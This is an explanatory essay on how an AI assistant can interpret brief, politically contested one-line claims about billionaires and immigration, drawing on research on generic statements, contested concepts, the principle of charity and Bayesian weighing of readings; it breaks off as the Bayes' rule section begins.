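# How an AI assistant should read short, politically charged claims when the user's intent is unclear

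## What a short contested claim leaves open

People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to do something specific, like fix a paragraph or explain a tax form. Sometimes, though, they type only a few words of opinion on a politically divisive issue, without saying what they mean or what they want back. The assistant still has to reply, and it can settle on one interpretation, allow for several, or ask the user what they meant. Linguists, philosophers, pollsters and people who study language models have all worked on parts of this problem. Users feel misheard when the assistant answers something they did not mean, and they have a reason to stop trusting it if it places them in the wrong political camp.

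Suppose one user types only "Billionaires shouldn't exist." and another types only "Immigration is out of control." Most people would hear the first message as left-wing and the second as right-wing, but they could tell little else from either. The first user might want a new tax, a different economy, or an argument. The second might mean the queue at the border, the yearly total, or the immigrants themselves. Neither has asked for anything or explained why they raised the subject.

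A reading here means one specific thing a user could have meant by the words, including what they want back. Both messages have many readings because several parts of the sentence can be taken in more than one way.

### Content, purpose and motive

The word "intent" covers three things. The first is the content the user meant, such as that governments should tax large fortunes far more heavily. The second is the purpose of the message, or what the user was doing by sending it, which determines what kind of reply would be useful. The third is the motive, the reason the user cares about the subject or wrote at all.

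The philosophers Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, similarly distinguish what an argument is about from why people have it. In their example, Martha and George are a couple shopping for a car, and they argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they must decide what to buy. The argument is still about the merits of Subarus, and Plunkett and Sundell think it is a mistake to include the reason for having it in the content of what either person expresses.

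An assistant often doesn't need to know the user's motive. Suppose the first user means that governments should tax large fortunes far more, and wants to hear the best objections. The strongest are that the assets are hard to value, that owners may move abroad, and that the tax may discourage investment. These are the same whether the user lost a job at a company with a very rich owner, holds a religious view about wealth, envies the rich, or is preparing for a debate. Now suppose the other user means that border procedures are failing, and wants to know whether the figures support this. The figures are the same whether that user is worried about rents in their town, waited four years for a visa, works for the border agency, or dislikes foreigners.

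An assistant should not usually start with the user's motive, because motive is what it is least able to know and can most easily do without, and guessing at it can easily insult the user. Motive does matter when it is the only clue to the claim's content or purpose, when the user seems to be in distress, or when the user uses coded language, which is wording that seems ordinary to most people but carries a further message to some.

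### No quantity

Neither "Billionaires shouldn't exist" nor "Immigration is out of control" contains a quantity word like "all", "most" or "some". Linguists call a general claim about a category without such a word a generic, as in "Tigers are striped". "Billionaires shouldn't exist" has the same form with a "should" in it. "Immigration is out of control" fits the definition less closely, since its subject is a process rather than a group of people or animals, but it also doesn't specify how many people are arriving, by which routes, into which country, or compared with which year.

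Whether people accept a generic sentence doesn't depend only on how many members of the group it fits. "Ducks lay eggs" strikes people as true and "Ducks are female" does not, although more ducks are female than lay eggs. People also accept "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry it. Both examples appear in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, in which the philosophers and psychologists Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) also describe and repeat the key experiment on how people use such sentences.

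In 2010, Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman ran an experiment with invented animals, so that participants couldn't rely on facts they already knew. One group read a generic such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated the percentage of lorches that do. Another group learned the percentage first (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90) and then judged whether the sentence was true or false. The first group's estimates averaged about 95%. In the second group, the percentages at which people answered "true" averaged about 70%. The gap disappeared when the sentence included "most."

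The 70% is the mean of all the levels a participant accepted, not the lowest level they would accept. Someone who answered "true" at every level would score 50, and someone who answered "true" only from 50% upwards would score 70. So the result is consistent with a good deal of acceptance at low levels, and some participants did call the sentence true when only 10% or 30% of the animals had the feathers. This doesn't mean that evidence is irrelevant. When Cella and colleagues ran their own version, people were much more willing to accept a generic as the percentage rose.

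Their main addition was to test it on groups of people. They told 213 American adults about either animals or people living on a large island, using sentences such as "Xs sleep under trees". The gap between what people accept and what they infer was about as large for human groups as for animals. This is a little surprising, because participants in a separate study expected the human groups to be more varied than the animal ones. The generic form seems to have overridden that expectation.

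Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman also found that people accept a generic more readily when the trait is dangerous or distinctive. This would matter for political claims, since so many of them are about harm. In *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) confirmed an effect of danger in three experiments but concluded that earlier work may have overestimated its size.

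Two rival accounts try to explain why listeners infer so much from a generic claim, and on both, much of the quantity comes from the listener. On Tessler and Goodman's account, which Cella and colleagues summarise, a listener takes the speaker to mean that the share of the category with the trait is above some threshold, θ. For "most", θ is fixed at 50%. For a generic, the listener sets θ using what they already know about the world, and usually sets it high. The speaker, meanwhile, uses the generic if it would move an uninformed listener's estimate closer to the truth. Someone who has never heard that mosquitoes carry malaria starts with an estimate near zero, so "Mosquitoes carry malaria" improves their estimate even though few mosquitoes carry it. On Van Rooij and Schulz's account, people confuse how typical a trait seems of a group with how common it is.

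Political claims carry a similar risk, although they differ from claims about invented animals and islanders, and a sentence with "shouldn't" in it has no percentage to estimate. A user thinking of three particular media owners can sincerely type "Billionaires shouldn't exist," and a user who has just watched a report about one overcrowded processing centre can sincerely type "Immigration is out of control." The reader hears a claim about every billionaire, including the novelist and the lottery winner, or every kind of immigration, including nurses on work visas. An assistant that argues against the universal claim has added the "all" itself. A language model also may not interpret these claims as a person would. *Generics in science communication* compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret research conclusions, and found their interpretations misaligned.

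### Contested words

Adding "all" or "some" would not clear everything up, because people also disagree about the other words. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher Gallie (1956) compared two quarrels about a painting. If people disagree about whether the artist used oils or tempera, they agree about what the words mean and can check. If they disagree about whether the painting is a work of art, checking won't help, because they disagree about the proper use of "work of art". Gallie thought some quarrels like this are genuine, with respectable arguments and evidence on each side, even though argument can't end them.

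Gallie illustrated this with an imaginary sport, a bit like skittles, that has no points and no judges. Each team bowls in its own style, one relying on speed, another on direction or spin. Each team's supporters call their side "the champions", meaning that it plays the game best. Gallie argued that "democracy" and "art" work in the same way. People use these words to praise something that has several parts, and they can rank the parts differently without contradicting themselves. New circumstances can unpredictably change what a good example looks like. Each side also knows that others apply the word differently, and uses it against them. Gallie anticipated the objection that these people are playing different games under one name. He answered that they must all trace their version back to a shared model that they recognise as the way to play.

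"Control" fits this description fairly well. Most people value having immigration under control, and this involves several things: deciding who may enter, handling claims in reasonable time, removing the people the state has refused, keeping the total near a target, and knowing who is in the country. People rank these differently. If a government improved on four of them, a user who cares most about the fifth would still type the same sentence.

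No single word in "Billionaires shouldn't exist" is so plainly open to dispute. A billionaire is a person with at least a thousand million of some currency. The contested concept is implied by "shouldn't" and is probably justice, or else democracy, which was one of Gallie's own examples. A person who thinks justice is mainly about what people have earned and a person who thinks it is mainly about equal standing could both write the sentence, but they would disagree about a surgeon who made two billion from inventing a lifesaving device. It is doubtful that either message meets Gallie's last condition, since a single line doesn't show that the user knows other people apply the words differently.

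Plunkett and Sundell use the term "metalinguistic negotiation" for a dispute about how to use a word that people conduct by using the word. Such disputes can arise even when people agree on the facts. In one example, Oscar and Callie are cooking chili. Both have tasted it and agree on how it tastes, but Oscar calls it spicy and Callie denies it. They are settling how hot a dish has to be before they call it "spicy", which matters because cooks tend to stop adding spice once everybody has agreed on that label. Plunkett and Sundell also mention disputes over the word "rich" when the question is whom to tax. Their most serious example is whether waterboarding is torture. One speaker follows the United Nations, which defines torture by severe suffering inflicted to get information or to punish. Another follows a former practice of the US Justice Department, which required pain on the level of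 death, organ failure or lasting damage to the body. Each speaks truly by their own definition, but they still disagree about something important.

"Out of control" works much like "spicy". Two people can look at the same table of arrivals and disagree about whether the label fits, because applying it implies that the government should act. The other message raises a problem like the one with "rich". The user has drawn a line at a billion, and someone who knows the same facts about the distribution of wealth may draw it somewhere else or refuse to draw one.

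Marques, however, argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that disputes about word use are neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine disagreement about values. That seems right for at least some users, since two people could agree on every definition and still want opposite things done about large fortunes. An assistant that offers a definition will therefore sometimes show the user where the disagreement lies, but will seldom end it.

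Even a word with an official definition can bring different things to mind. British statistics follow the United Nations in counting as an immigrant anyone who changes their country of usual residence for at least a year, according to slides from a talk on the website of INED, the French institute for demographic research. That includes many students. Blinder (2015), in *Imagined Immigration*, asked members of the British public whom they had in mind, and found that they thought of asylum seekers and permanent arrivals and mostly ignored international students. The Migration Observatory at Oxford put the share who thought of students or temporary migrants at under a third. HuffPost's *What Do the British Think About Immigration?* compared the Observatory's survey with the official figures of the time. Asylum seekers came to mind for 62% of people but made up 4% of the inflow, while students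 made up 37%. The polling company Kantar reports a difference by age, with 77% of people over 65 thinking of asylum seekers, against about half of those under 35.

These figures are old and British, but they are relevant to how an assistant replies. If it answers "Immigration is out of control" with the total net migration figure, it may be talking about students to someone who meant small boats. Blinder also found that how people picture immigrants is correlated with how strongly they want immigration reduced, though the correlation doesn't show which comes first. Presumably "billionaires" also brings different people to mind, a founder for one user and an heir or an oligarch for another.

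*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), by the psychologists Marti, Wu and colleagues, suggests that people differ in what they mean by common words more often than they think. The researchers asked about 1,800 Americans questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Half the participants judged animals, and the other half judged politicians such as Abraham Lincoln and Hillary Clinton. Each person answered every question twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they weren't guessing. Two people picked at random agreed only about half the time. The researchers then grouped participants with similar patterns of answers, using a statistical model biased toward few clusters. They concluded that a common noun has at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the population. The chance that two random people share a variant was 14 to 70% for the animals,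 depending on the animal, and 13 to 33% for the politicians.

The participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer they had. They guessed about two-thirds over most of the range of actual agreement. Even when almost nobody agreed with them, most believed they were in the majority.

The variants here are fine-grained. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin without ever misunderstanding each other about finches. Marti and colleagues also tested only animals and named politicians, not policy terms, so their count of variants should not be applied to "control" or "immigration". The overconfidence finding is more useful because it suggests why people send such short messages. A user who assumes everyone means the same thing by "out of control" sees no reason to explain it.

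A user's politics is only a partial guide to what they mean by a word. Ipsos' *Americans divided on whether "woke" is a compliment or insult* (2023) asked 1,023 adults what it means to be "woke". Most Democrats (78%) chose being informed about and aware of social injustices, while most Republicans (56%) chose being overly politically correct and policing other people's words. An assistant that assumed the usual Republican meaning would still have been wrong about the 44% of Republicans who did not choose it.

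In *What's woke?*, the political scientists VanDreew, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed 1,126 people pairs of lists, each a mixture of groups, companies, politicians and policies, and asked them to pick the list that was more woke. Democrats and Republicans differed significantly on only 11 of 100 items, though they seemed to rely on different cues. The best predictor of Republicans' choices was whether the items were linked to the Democratic Party, and for Democrats it was whether the items were progressive on race and gender. VanDreew and colleagues describe this as broad agreement, which is perhaps a bit generous, because the correlation between the two parties' ratings was only 0.31 and many items sat near the middle of the scale for everyone. Still, people who define a word in opposite ways may apply it to many of the same things. Knowing a user's party would therefore help an assistant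 work out what they mean, but less than the Ipsos poll suggests, and with the two short messages the assistant has only guessed the party from the message itself.

### Fact or value judgement

Sorting the examples by grammar, with "shouldn't" marking value judgements and "is" marking facts, is easy but would lead an assistant to treat users unequally. It would discuss ethics with the user who objects to billionaires but fact-check and correct the user who objects to the state of immigration. People on the right would notice the difference and could reasonably object to it.

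The sorting is wrong about both claims anyway. The claim about billionaires usually rests on beliefs that evidence can support or undermine: that fortunes of this size come mostly from market power or inheritance, that they buy political influence, and that heavy taxes on them would raise real money. The claim about immigration contains a standard as well as a description, because calling something "out of control" compares it with how much control there ought to be. Philosophers call a word "thick" when the conditions for applying it are partly descriptive and partly evaluative. Plunkett and Sundell suggest "athlete" and "torture" as examples, and "out of control" is another good candidate. Plunkett and Sundell also cite Väyrynen, who thinks the evaluation is not strictly part of a thick word's meaning, though this is disputed.

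Each user's claim has a factual part, which evidence could partly support or undermine, and a part that evidence can't address. This mixture belongs to the claim's framing, meaning the assumptions and loaded words built into it. Some users care only about the factual part and would welcome numbers, while others have seen the numbers and object to them.

### What the user is doing

Even if the content of the claim were perfectly clear, the assistant would still not know why the user sent it. The user may be asserting a view and expecting a discussion, or testing which side the assistant takes, perhaps to post the result. They may be venting after reading about a billionaire's spending or waiting on hold with a visa office. They may be joking, or quoting a placard or a relative. They may also be asking whether the claim is true and have left off the question mark, as people do when they are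 used to search engines.

A reply that suits one of these purposes may not suit another. A table of asylum decisions helps someone checking whether the claim is true but will irritate someone who is venting. Four arguments against a wealth tax help someone preparing for a debate but seem like a lecture to someone who made a joke. Someone who is quoting does not hold the view, so a reply that begins by respecting "your view" attributes it to the wrong person.

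A friend can usually tell what you mean by a short political claim. The friend hears your tone of voice, remembers that you marched against the bank bailouts or that your wife's visa took three years, and can quickly correct a wrong guess after seeing your face. An assistant often has none of these clues. Typed words have no tone of voice, and although some products remember earlier conversations, the assistant knows nothing about many of its users.

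An assistant also differs from a friend in that its habits amount to a policy, applied to everyone who types the same words. If it tends to read hostility into "Immigration is out of control", it will do so whether the sender is a border officer, a student with a debate motion, an immigrant fed up with the backlog, or someone who really is hostile. If it tends to read "Billionaires shouldn't exist" as a call for confiscation, it will read it that way from a tax economist, a churchgoer and a teenager repeating a slogan. Because a wrong guess would be repeated with many people, the assistant needs a reply that works tolerably well for everyone likely to send the message. Such a reply is harder to find and may not be ideal for any one of them.

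### Three readings of each message

For each message, three versions of the content cover much of what users are likely to mean.

| "Billionaires shouldn't exist." | "Immigration is out of control." |
|---|---|
| Governments should tax large fortunes far more. | Border procedures are failing. |
| An economy that produces such fortunes is unjust. | The numbers are too high. |
| The state should seize the fortunes. | Immigrants are unwelcome. |

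The entries in each column are more independent than points on a scale from mild to extreme. A person can believe that border procedures are failing and still want more immigration, through routes that work. Another can think the procedures work efficiently but let in too many people. On billionaires, someone may want much higher taxes while admiring several of them and thinking the economy broadly fair. Someone else may think the whole system unjust but oppose any special tax, because they would rather change the rules on monopolies and inheritance so that fortunes shrink without one.

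The bottom row needs the most care. Some people do believe that "the state should seize the fortunes" or that "immigrants are unwelcome", and some of them will express those views in exactly the words of these two messages. An assistant that ruled these readings out would misunderstand those users. But neither message contains them. To get from "immigration" to "immigrants", the reader has to replace a process with the people in it. To get from "shouldn't exist" to "seize", the reader has to pick one drastic method out of the many that would leave a country with no billionaires. Extreme attribution is treating a user as holding a more extreme view than the one they expressed or hold. It can happen to either user, and a fair assistant has to guard against it equally in both cases.

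A stance is a person's position on a proposition, often recorded on a scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The table has three propositions in each column, so "this user is against immigration" does not identify a stance on any of them. The table also leaves out purposes. A person may assert, question, quote or joke about any of the six propositions. With the three propositions in one column and about six purposes, a three-word message already has about eighteen readings, more than anyone could answer. One way to narrow them is the principle of charity, under which one prefers, among plausible readings, those that make the speaker reasonable. Another is to ask a clarifying question that would separate the readings still open, though models often fail to ask one.

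Sometimes the user narrows the possible readings by adding a short question to the claim, as in "Billionaires shouldn't exist. What tax rate would that take?" or "Immigration is out of control. How long does an asylum claim take now?" Either question gives the assistant something definite to answer, though the user's reason for asking is still unclear.

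## The principle of charity and its limits

Most short political messages come without a follow-up question, so the assistant has to narrow down the possible interpretations some other way. The principle of charity favours interpretations that make the speaker "reasonable", which can mean that the speaker is right, or only that they drew a sensible conclusion from what they had seen. Philosophers have written rules for both meanings, and these rules can lead to different interpretations of what the same person meant.

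### Charity as a rule of translation

Suppose a user types "Immigration is out of control" in a country where total immigration has fallen for two years but the number of undecided asylum claims has doubled. The government has just housed several hundred asylum seekers in a hotel in the user's town. The assistant knows from earlier in the conversation that the user has followed that story closely but has never seen the national figures. The user might mean that border procedures are failing, which the asylum backlog supports, or that immigration is too high and rising every year, which is partly false.

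Neil Wilson introduced the principle of charity in 1959, in an article about what names refer to. Govier (1987), in *A New Approach to Charity*, quotes his rule that the interpreter should take a name to stand for whichever individual "will make the largest possible number of statements true". "Immigration" doesn't name an individual, but the rule extends to it easily enough. If the word means the asylum system, the user's sentence is true, and if it means the total inflow, the sentence is probably false. So the assistant should choose the first reading. However, Wilson's rule works best when someone has made many statements, and here the user has made only one.

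W. V. O. Quine took the idea from Wilson and applied it to a linguist translating an unfamiliar language. Quine argued that when a speaker seems to assert something startlingly false, the linguist should suspect the translation, because "silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". Lander University's *The Principle of Charity in Philosophy* repeats his example of a Spaniard who says "No hay nada", literally "there is not nothing". A sober translator treats "no" and "nada" as two halves of one negative, rather than concluding, as a lover of paradox might, that the Spaniard rejects the logic of double negation. Quine thought people also reinterpret words in their own language, such as when a neighbour uses "cool" or "square" in an unexpected way.

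Quine's maxim rules out reading the user's message as a claim that nobody controls any part of immigration, which would be a silly belief in a country with visas and border guards. It doesn't help determine whether the user means that procedures are failing or that numbers are too high. Believing that immigration is rising when it is falling is an ordinary mistake rather than a silly one.

Donald Davidson argued that interpretation needs charity because an interpreter has to know what somebody believes to work out what their sentences mean, and has to know what their sentences mean to work out what they believe. *The Paradox of Charity* (Lewiński, 2012) sets out Davidson's example of Kurt, a German speaker. An interpreter who knows no German notices that Kurt assents to "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby. If Kurt is usually right about the weather, the sentence probably means that it is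 raining. Without some such assumption about his beliefs, it could mean anything. So the interpreter assumes that speakers are "right as often as plausibly possible", judged by the interpreter's own view of what is right, and uses that assumption to work out what their sentences mean. Later evidence can overturn the assumption in particular cases, and Davidson left room for errors that the interpreter can explain.

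On Davidson's account, charity is a requirement for understanding other people, not an optional kindness. He later acknowledged that the name was somewhat misleading, according to Dresner (2011), in *The Principle of Charity and Intercultural Communication*. But his argument gives little help with interpreting a single political sentence. The agreement it requires is mostly about trivial things, such as whether the cat is on the table, and the user and the assistant already agree on a huge number of these. Dresner points out that if one interpretation preserves enough agreement, a close variant will too. An assistant therefore can't appeal to Davidson to justify choosing whichever reading it agrees with. Choosing that way would lead it to keep reading its own politics into other people's messages.

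Richard Grandy proposed a rival rule, the principle of humanity, in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). It says interpreters should assume that a speaker's beliefs are connected to the world much as their own are. Daniel Dennett's version, which Lander University also quotes, is to attribute the attitudes "one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". Someone who had watched the hotel fill up but had seen no national figures would probably think immigration was rising. The principle of humanity therefore supports the reading about numbers, even though that reading makes the user wrong, while Wilson's rule supports the reading about procedures because it makes them right.

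Stern, in *How Should We Interpret Dead Philosophers?*, describes a similar conflict. A woman in the seventeenth century accuses her neighbour of being a witch. If she believes in witches, she is wrong but rational for her time, since the authorities told her that witches existed. If she doesn't believe in them, she has avoided the false belief but is lying about her neighbour. Stern isn't sure which reading is the charitable one.

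Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how those facts settle what Karl believes, wants and means. A crude principle of charity would give Karl our own beliefs and desires as far as possible. Lewis preferred to allow for Karl's evidence and training, and to ascribe to him even the mistakes we would have made in his place. The improved rule covers both beliefs and desires:

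- There must be some method of reasoning that leads from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly Karl's beliefs.
- There must be some set of basic values that leads from our beliefs to roughly our desires, and from Karl's beliefs to roughly Karl's desires.

The match is only rough because upbringing changes people, and Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel.

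For the user near the hotel, the crude rule favours the reading about procedures, but the improved rule favours the reading about numbers. The clause about values also counts against concluding that this user simply finds immigrants unwelcome, if the interpreter doesn't share that attitude and the user's situation already explains the message. Lewis added a Rationalization Principle, under which the beliefs and desires we ascribe to a person should give them good reasons for what they do. This user typed a sentence to an AI assistant, so a good reading should include something they could want from it in reply.

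Grandy's rule and Wilson's can also lead to different readings of "Billionaires shouldn't exist." Suppose the user has just read a viral post claiming that a small wealth tax would pay for the entire health service, and the assistant knows it would pay for only a fraction. Under Grandy's principle of humanity, the assistant would take the user to mean that governments should tax large fortunes far more, since a person who believed the post would probably want that. Under Wilson's rule of maximising truth, it would take the user to mean that an economy producing such fortunes is unjust, because this reading doesn't commit the user to the false figure.

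Some evidence suggests that people treat each other roughly as the improved rule requires. Madsen, Oaksford and colleagues (2024), in *An Epistemic Principle of Charity in Informal Argument Evaluation*, showed 232 people short dialogues containing fallacious arguments. Some participants rated how convinced they were themselves, from 0 to 100 (average 46), and others rated how convinced a person in the dialogue should be (average 47). In a second study, participants seemed to expect that others might start from different beliefs but would revise them in broadly the same way. This is only indirect support, because participants judged how convinced the other person *should* be and did not have to interpret an ambiguous sentence.

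Lewis warned that his problem of working out what Karl believes, wants and means is not a real-life task. His imaginary interpreter has all the physical facts about Karl, whereas an assistant often has one line of text and doesn't know what prompted it. To ask what someone in the user's circumstances would believe, the assistant must first decide what those circumstances are, and it may guess them from a stereotype of people who complain about immigration or billionaires.

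### Charity towards an argument

Critical thinking textbooks recommend a different kind of charity. *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation* (Stevens, 2025) defines it as interpreting another person's arguments as giving stronger rather than weaker reasons, where the wording and background make this plausible, even if one's first impression was less kind. People who ignore this rule can still understand plain English, though they may be unfair or waste their effort.

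"Billionaires shouldn't exist" and "Immigration is out of control" are claims without arguments, so there is nothing to strengthen until the user adds a reason. Suppose they type "Billionaires shouldn't exist, because nobody earns a billion." This could mean that nobody has ever made that much money, which is plainly false, or that nobody's own work deserves that much. Similarly, "Immigration is out of control, because nobody knows who is here" could mean that the state has no records of anyone, or that it can't count the people who have overstayed their visas. In both cases, the second reading is stronger, fits the wording, and is the more natural thing to say.

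It is hard to know how far charity should go. Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett distinguished five strengths of charity, from not assuming in advance that people are irrational to never interpreting them as irrational. Govier accepts the first three, up to the rule that one shouldn't judge people irrational without an empirically justified account of what they are doing. Anything stronger makes the interpreter ignore evidence. If somebody writes to a newspaper that Calgary is unfriendly because people at the zoo were unfriendly to them, the word "because" shows that they meant to give an argument, and it is a bad one. The interpreter shouldn't try to turn it into a better one. But when the president of Atomic Energy of Canada said that reactor waste could be "safely" buried, he could have meant with no risk or with a small, acceptable risk. Govier would assume he meant the small risk, provided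 he was arguing sincerely.

An interpreter uses this "moderate" charity to break ties, choosing the reading that gives the most plausible argument when the wording and context support several equally. Edward (2022), in *An alternative to charitable interpretation, with H.L.A. Hart*, similarly confines charity to cases where two readings fit the evidence equally well and one is less erroneous. Exact ties must be rare, and Govier admits that the typical case is less tidy. This is one reason to treat charity as a matter of probability.

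### Accuracy, cooperation and respect

Charity might make interpreters more accurate. People tend to hear arguments for conclusions they dislike as weaker than they are, and Stevens argues that looking for a stronger version corrects for this. Stern gives an everyday case in which charity clearly works. A friend who has agreed to meet at the weekend suggests "Saturday 4th October", but the 4th is a Tuesday. You assume she got the date wrong and means Saturday the 1st, because hardly anybody thinks that Tuesday falls at the weekend. But plenty of people are wrong about political facts, such as how many immigrants arrive or how much a wealth tax would raise, so a reading that spares the user such a mistake may well be wrong.

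Jonathan Adler defended charity by saying that the strongest version of an argument is the most severe test of whether its line of reasoning holds up. Govier answers that an interpreter who changes the premises is testing a different argument. Govier seems right if the aim is to answer a particular user, though Adler's advice is still good for someone who only wants to know whether the conclusion is true.

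The defence from cooperation starts with the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that people in a conversation expect each other to contribute in ways that suit its purpose. Govier applies this to argument, whose purpose is to exchange and weigh reasons. We may presume that somebody who appears to be arguing is trying to give good reasons, until we have evidence that they aren't. This presumption doesn't extend to a twenty-second television advertisement. The University of Idaho's *Expanded Notes on Charity* adds the practical benefit that people are more likely to accept a charitable restatement of their argument, which lets the discussion move forward. All this presupposes that the user is arguing. Someone who is venting or quoting a placard may not be offering reasons at all, so an assistant that reconstructs their argument may have misjudged what they were doing.

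Stevens bases the defence from respect on fairness between arguers. Anyone who argues at least pretends to take part in a good-faith exchange of reasons. Someone who accepts the other person's effort to understand them but makes none in return is free-riding. They also disrespect the other person as a reasonable being and harm them, since people's lives go badly when others don't hear their reasons. The duty to interpret others charitably is real, but other considerations can outweigh it.

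It is unclear how much of this applies to an AI assistant, which may not be owed a hearing in return, but the harm to the user doesn't depend on that. Respect can also be a reason to reject a flattering interpretation. Hegel wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at once, and Thagard and Nisbett argued that explaining away the contradiction would mean not taking him seriously. A user who says something mistaken may likewise prefer being corrected to having the claim reinterpreted as something true.

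### Motives and steelmen

Charity about content concerns what the user meant, and charity about motive concerns why they said it. An interpreter can offer one without the other. They might read "Billionaires shouldn't exist" as a demand to confiscate wealth and still believe that the user wants to help the poor. Or they might read "Immigration is out of control" as a complaint about border procedures but privately suspect that it hides a dislike of foreigners. This suspicion is easy to overlook because a reply can restate the claim fairly while its tone reveals the suspicion.

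The online essay *Doing principle-of-charity better* recommends keeping the possibility of good faith in mind instead of assuming it, since people who always assume it will get into trouble when they meet someone dishonest. It also suggests saying "misleading" instead of "disingenuous", which accuses somebody of misleading people on purpose. OpenAI goes further, with a rule that its models should assume the best intentions. An assistant seldom needs to assume anything about the user's intentions to answer a political one-liner.

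A steelman is the strongest version of a position, whether or not the speaker holds it. A steelman of the claim about billionaires might be that very large fortunes buy political influence, so a democracy has to limit them. For the claim about immigration, it might be that voters accept newcomers only while they trust the state to decide who enters, so disorder at the border eventually hurts immigrants too. Both are useful to someone preparing for a debate, but the user who made the claim may never have thought of the argument and may not care about it.

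Unlike a steelman, a charitable reading tries to say what a particular person meant, so it can be wrong about that person. Stern compares two books about Mary Wollstonecraft, one that reports what she thought and one that adapts her ideas for today. Someone might want both, but nobody wants the adaptation presented as a report of her views. Dennett, following Anatol Rapoport, advises critics to restate a view so well that its holder says "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." People can say this about an argument they had never considered, so their approval doesn't show whether the restatement is a charitable reading or a steelman.

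### Objections and replies

Stevens calls charity toxic when it does the damage it was supposed to prevent. In egocentric charity, the interpreter looks for a version of the argument that they themselves find strong. For example, a user might think that nobody should own a billion, whatever the economic effects, and the assistant takes them to be worried about tax revenue. Another might think that a nation should decide who joins it, and the assistant takes them to be worried about processing times. In both cases, the assistant has replaced the user's reason with a more familiar one. Objecting is awkward because the interpreter was being kind. The philosopher Lockard, whose work Stevens draws on, argues that mainstream interpreters regularly replace minority speakers' reasons in this way and so avoid a challenge to their own way of seeing things.

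The obvious remedy is what Stevens calls emic charity, a term adapted from anthropology. The interpreter works out why the argument seems strong to the speaker. This preserves the speaker's reason but can be condescending if the interpreter stops there. An assistant that only tells the user near the hotel that their feelings are understandable hasn't considered whether they have a point. Stevens therefore recommends "complex" charity, in which the interpreter first understands the reason as the speaker sees it and then asks whether it might be a good reason for anyone. If the reason works only after the interpreter changes it, the interpreter has found a genuine objection.

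Complex charity requires more knowledge of the speaker than an assistant usually has. But Stevens thinks the interpreter could also offer their own best version first and learn from the speaker's response. That suits an assistant better. Stevens also says that asking people what they mean won't always replace charity, because some people can't put their argument any better, and because an interpreter who has noticed only one reading won't see anything to ask about.

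Lewiński objects that charity towards one side of a dispute is often uncharitable to the other. If an analyst improves an argument, its critic appears to have misunderstood it. Lewiński would therefore use charity only when nothing else resolves doubt about an argument's meaning, and then for only one party, depending on whether the context calls for building a case or criticising one.

Lewiński's paradox can arise even when a user is alone with an assistant, because people often ask about quarrels they have had. Suppose a user's sister said "Billionaires shouldn't exist" and the user accused her of wanting to confiscate people's property. If the assistant decides that she only meant higher taxes, it makes the user look hysterical. If she said "Immigration is out of control" and the user called that hostile to immigrants, deciding that she only meant visa queues would have the same effect.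 The paradox is hard to escape for an interpreter who must pick one reading, but an assistant doesn't have to pick. It can explain that the sister's words allow both readings and that the two of them may have been arguing about different claims.

A third complaint is that an interpreter who silently replaces a claim with a better one is no longer responding to what the speaker said. *Doing principle-of-charity better* says never to apply the principle silently. Under this rule, an interpreter faced with a claim that seems to make no sense should say so, ask whether the speaker meant something else, or respond to both possibilities. Often there is no single charitable reading, because one candidate is true but trivial and another is interesting but implausible. "Immigration is out of control" is trivially true if it means that no government controls its borders perfectly, but few users would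 find it helpful for an assistant to agree with that.

Defenders of charity can reply that they never meant to let interpreters replace the arguer's claim. The logician Ralph Johnson, whom Lewiński quotes, summed up the limit as "Benefit of the doubt, si; whitewash, no!" Edward Damer's textbook, which Lander University quotes, advises giving the arguer the benefit of the doubt and, when possible, a chance to amend the restatement. *The Dialectical Principle of Charity* (Pruś and Sikora, 2023) uses a rule that Ignatius Loyola wrote in the sixteenth century to revise the principle so that the interpreter settles the meaning in dialogue with the arguer. These replies seem sound, but they support the objection to silent restatement, since users can't correct a restatement they never see.

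Charity may also excuse people who write unclearly. Govier discusses a newspaper columnist with perhaps 100,000 readers who wrote that existing nuclear weapons "will not disappear". He could have meant ever, or in the next ten or twenty years. A critic who charitably assumes the shorter period leaves readers free to accept the bolder claim, for which the columnist gave little support. Govier argues that the fair response is to point out the unclarity tactfully. This objection to charity is much weaker when somebody is typing to an assistant, because they have no audience to mislead and may have barely thought about the wording. The objection applies again if they ask for help turning the claim into a leaflet or a post, and the assistant should then mention that readers may take the claim in several ways.

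### The version an assistant can use

These objections leave a fairly modest principle of charity. An assistant should set aside a reading that makes the user seem absurd, unless something in the conversation supports it. It should keep readings that make the user mistaken or that it disagrees with, because sensible people are often mistaken and often disagree. The extreme readings of both messages therefore remain possible, though unproven.

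The assistant also shouldn't attribute a motive, even a flattering one, without evidence. Telling the first user that they obviously care about fairness is as much a guess as telling them they resent success. Praising the second user's respect for the rule of law has no more basis than accusing them of prejudice.

The assistant also should not replace the user's claim with a stronger one unless asked. The user near the hotel probably thinks immigration is rising, so they need to hear both that the national total has fallen and that the asylum queue has doubled. If the assistant only credited them with a good point about the queue, they would go on believing that immigration is rising. The user who read the viral post likewise needs to know how little of the health service the tax would pay for. If either user then asks for the strongest case for their position, the assistant can make it.

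## Weighing the possible readings by probability

Charity rules out absurd readings of a short political message but leaves several sensible ones. These aren't equally likely, and the assistant can use probability theory to weigh them.

### Bayes' rule

An interpreter needs two estimates for each reading. One is how common the reading is, meaning how many of the people who might be writing hold that view. The other is how likely a person who holds it is to choose these words. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, multiplies the two:

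P(reading | words) ∝ P(reading) × P(words | reading)

The left side is the probability of the reading given the words. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the interpreter rescales the results to add up to 100%. Statisticians call P(reading) the prior and P(words | reading) the likelihood.

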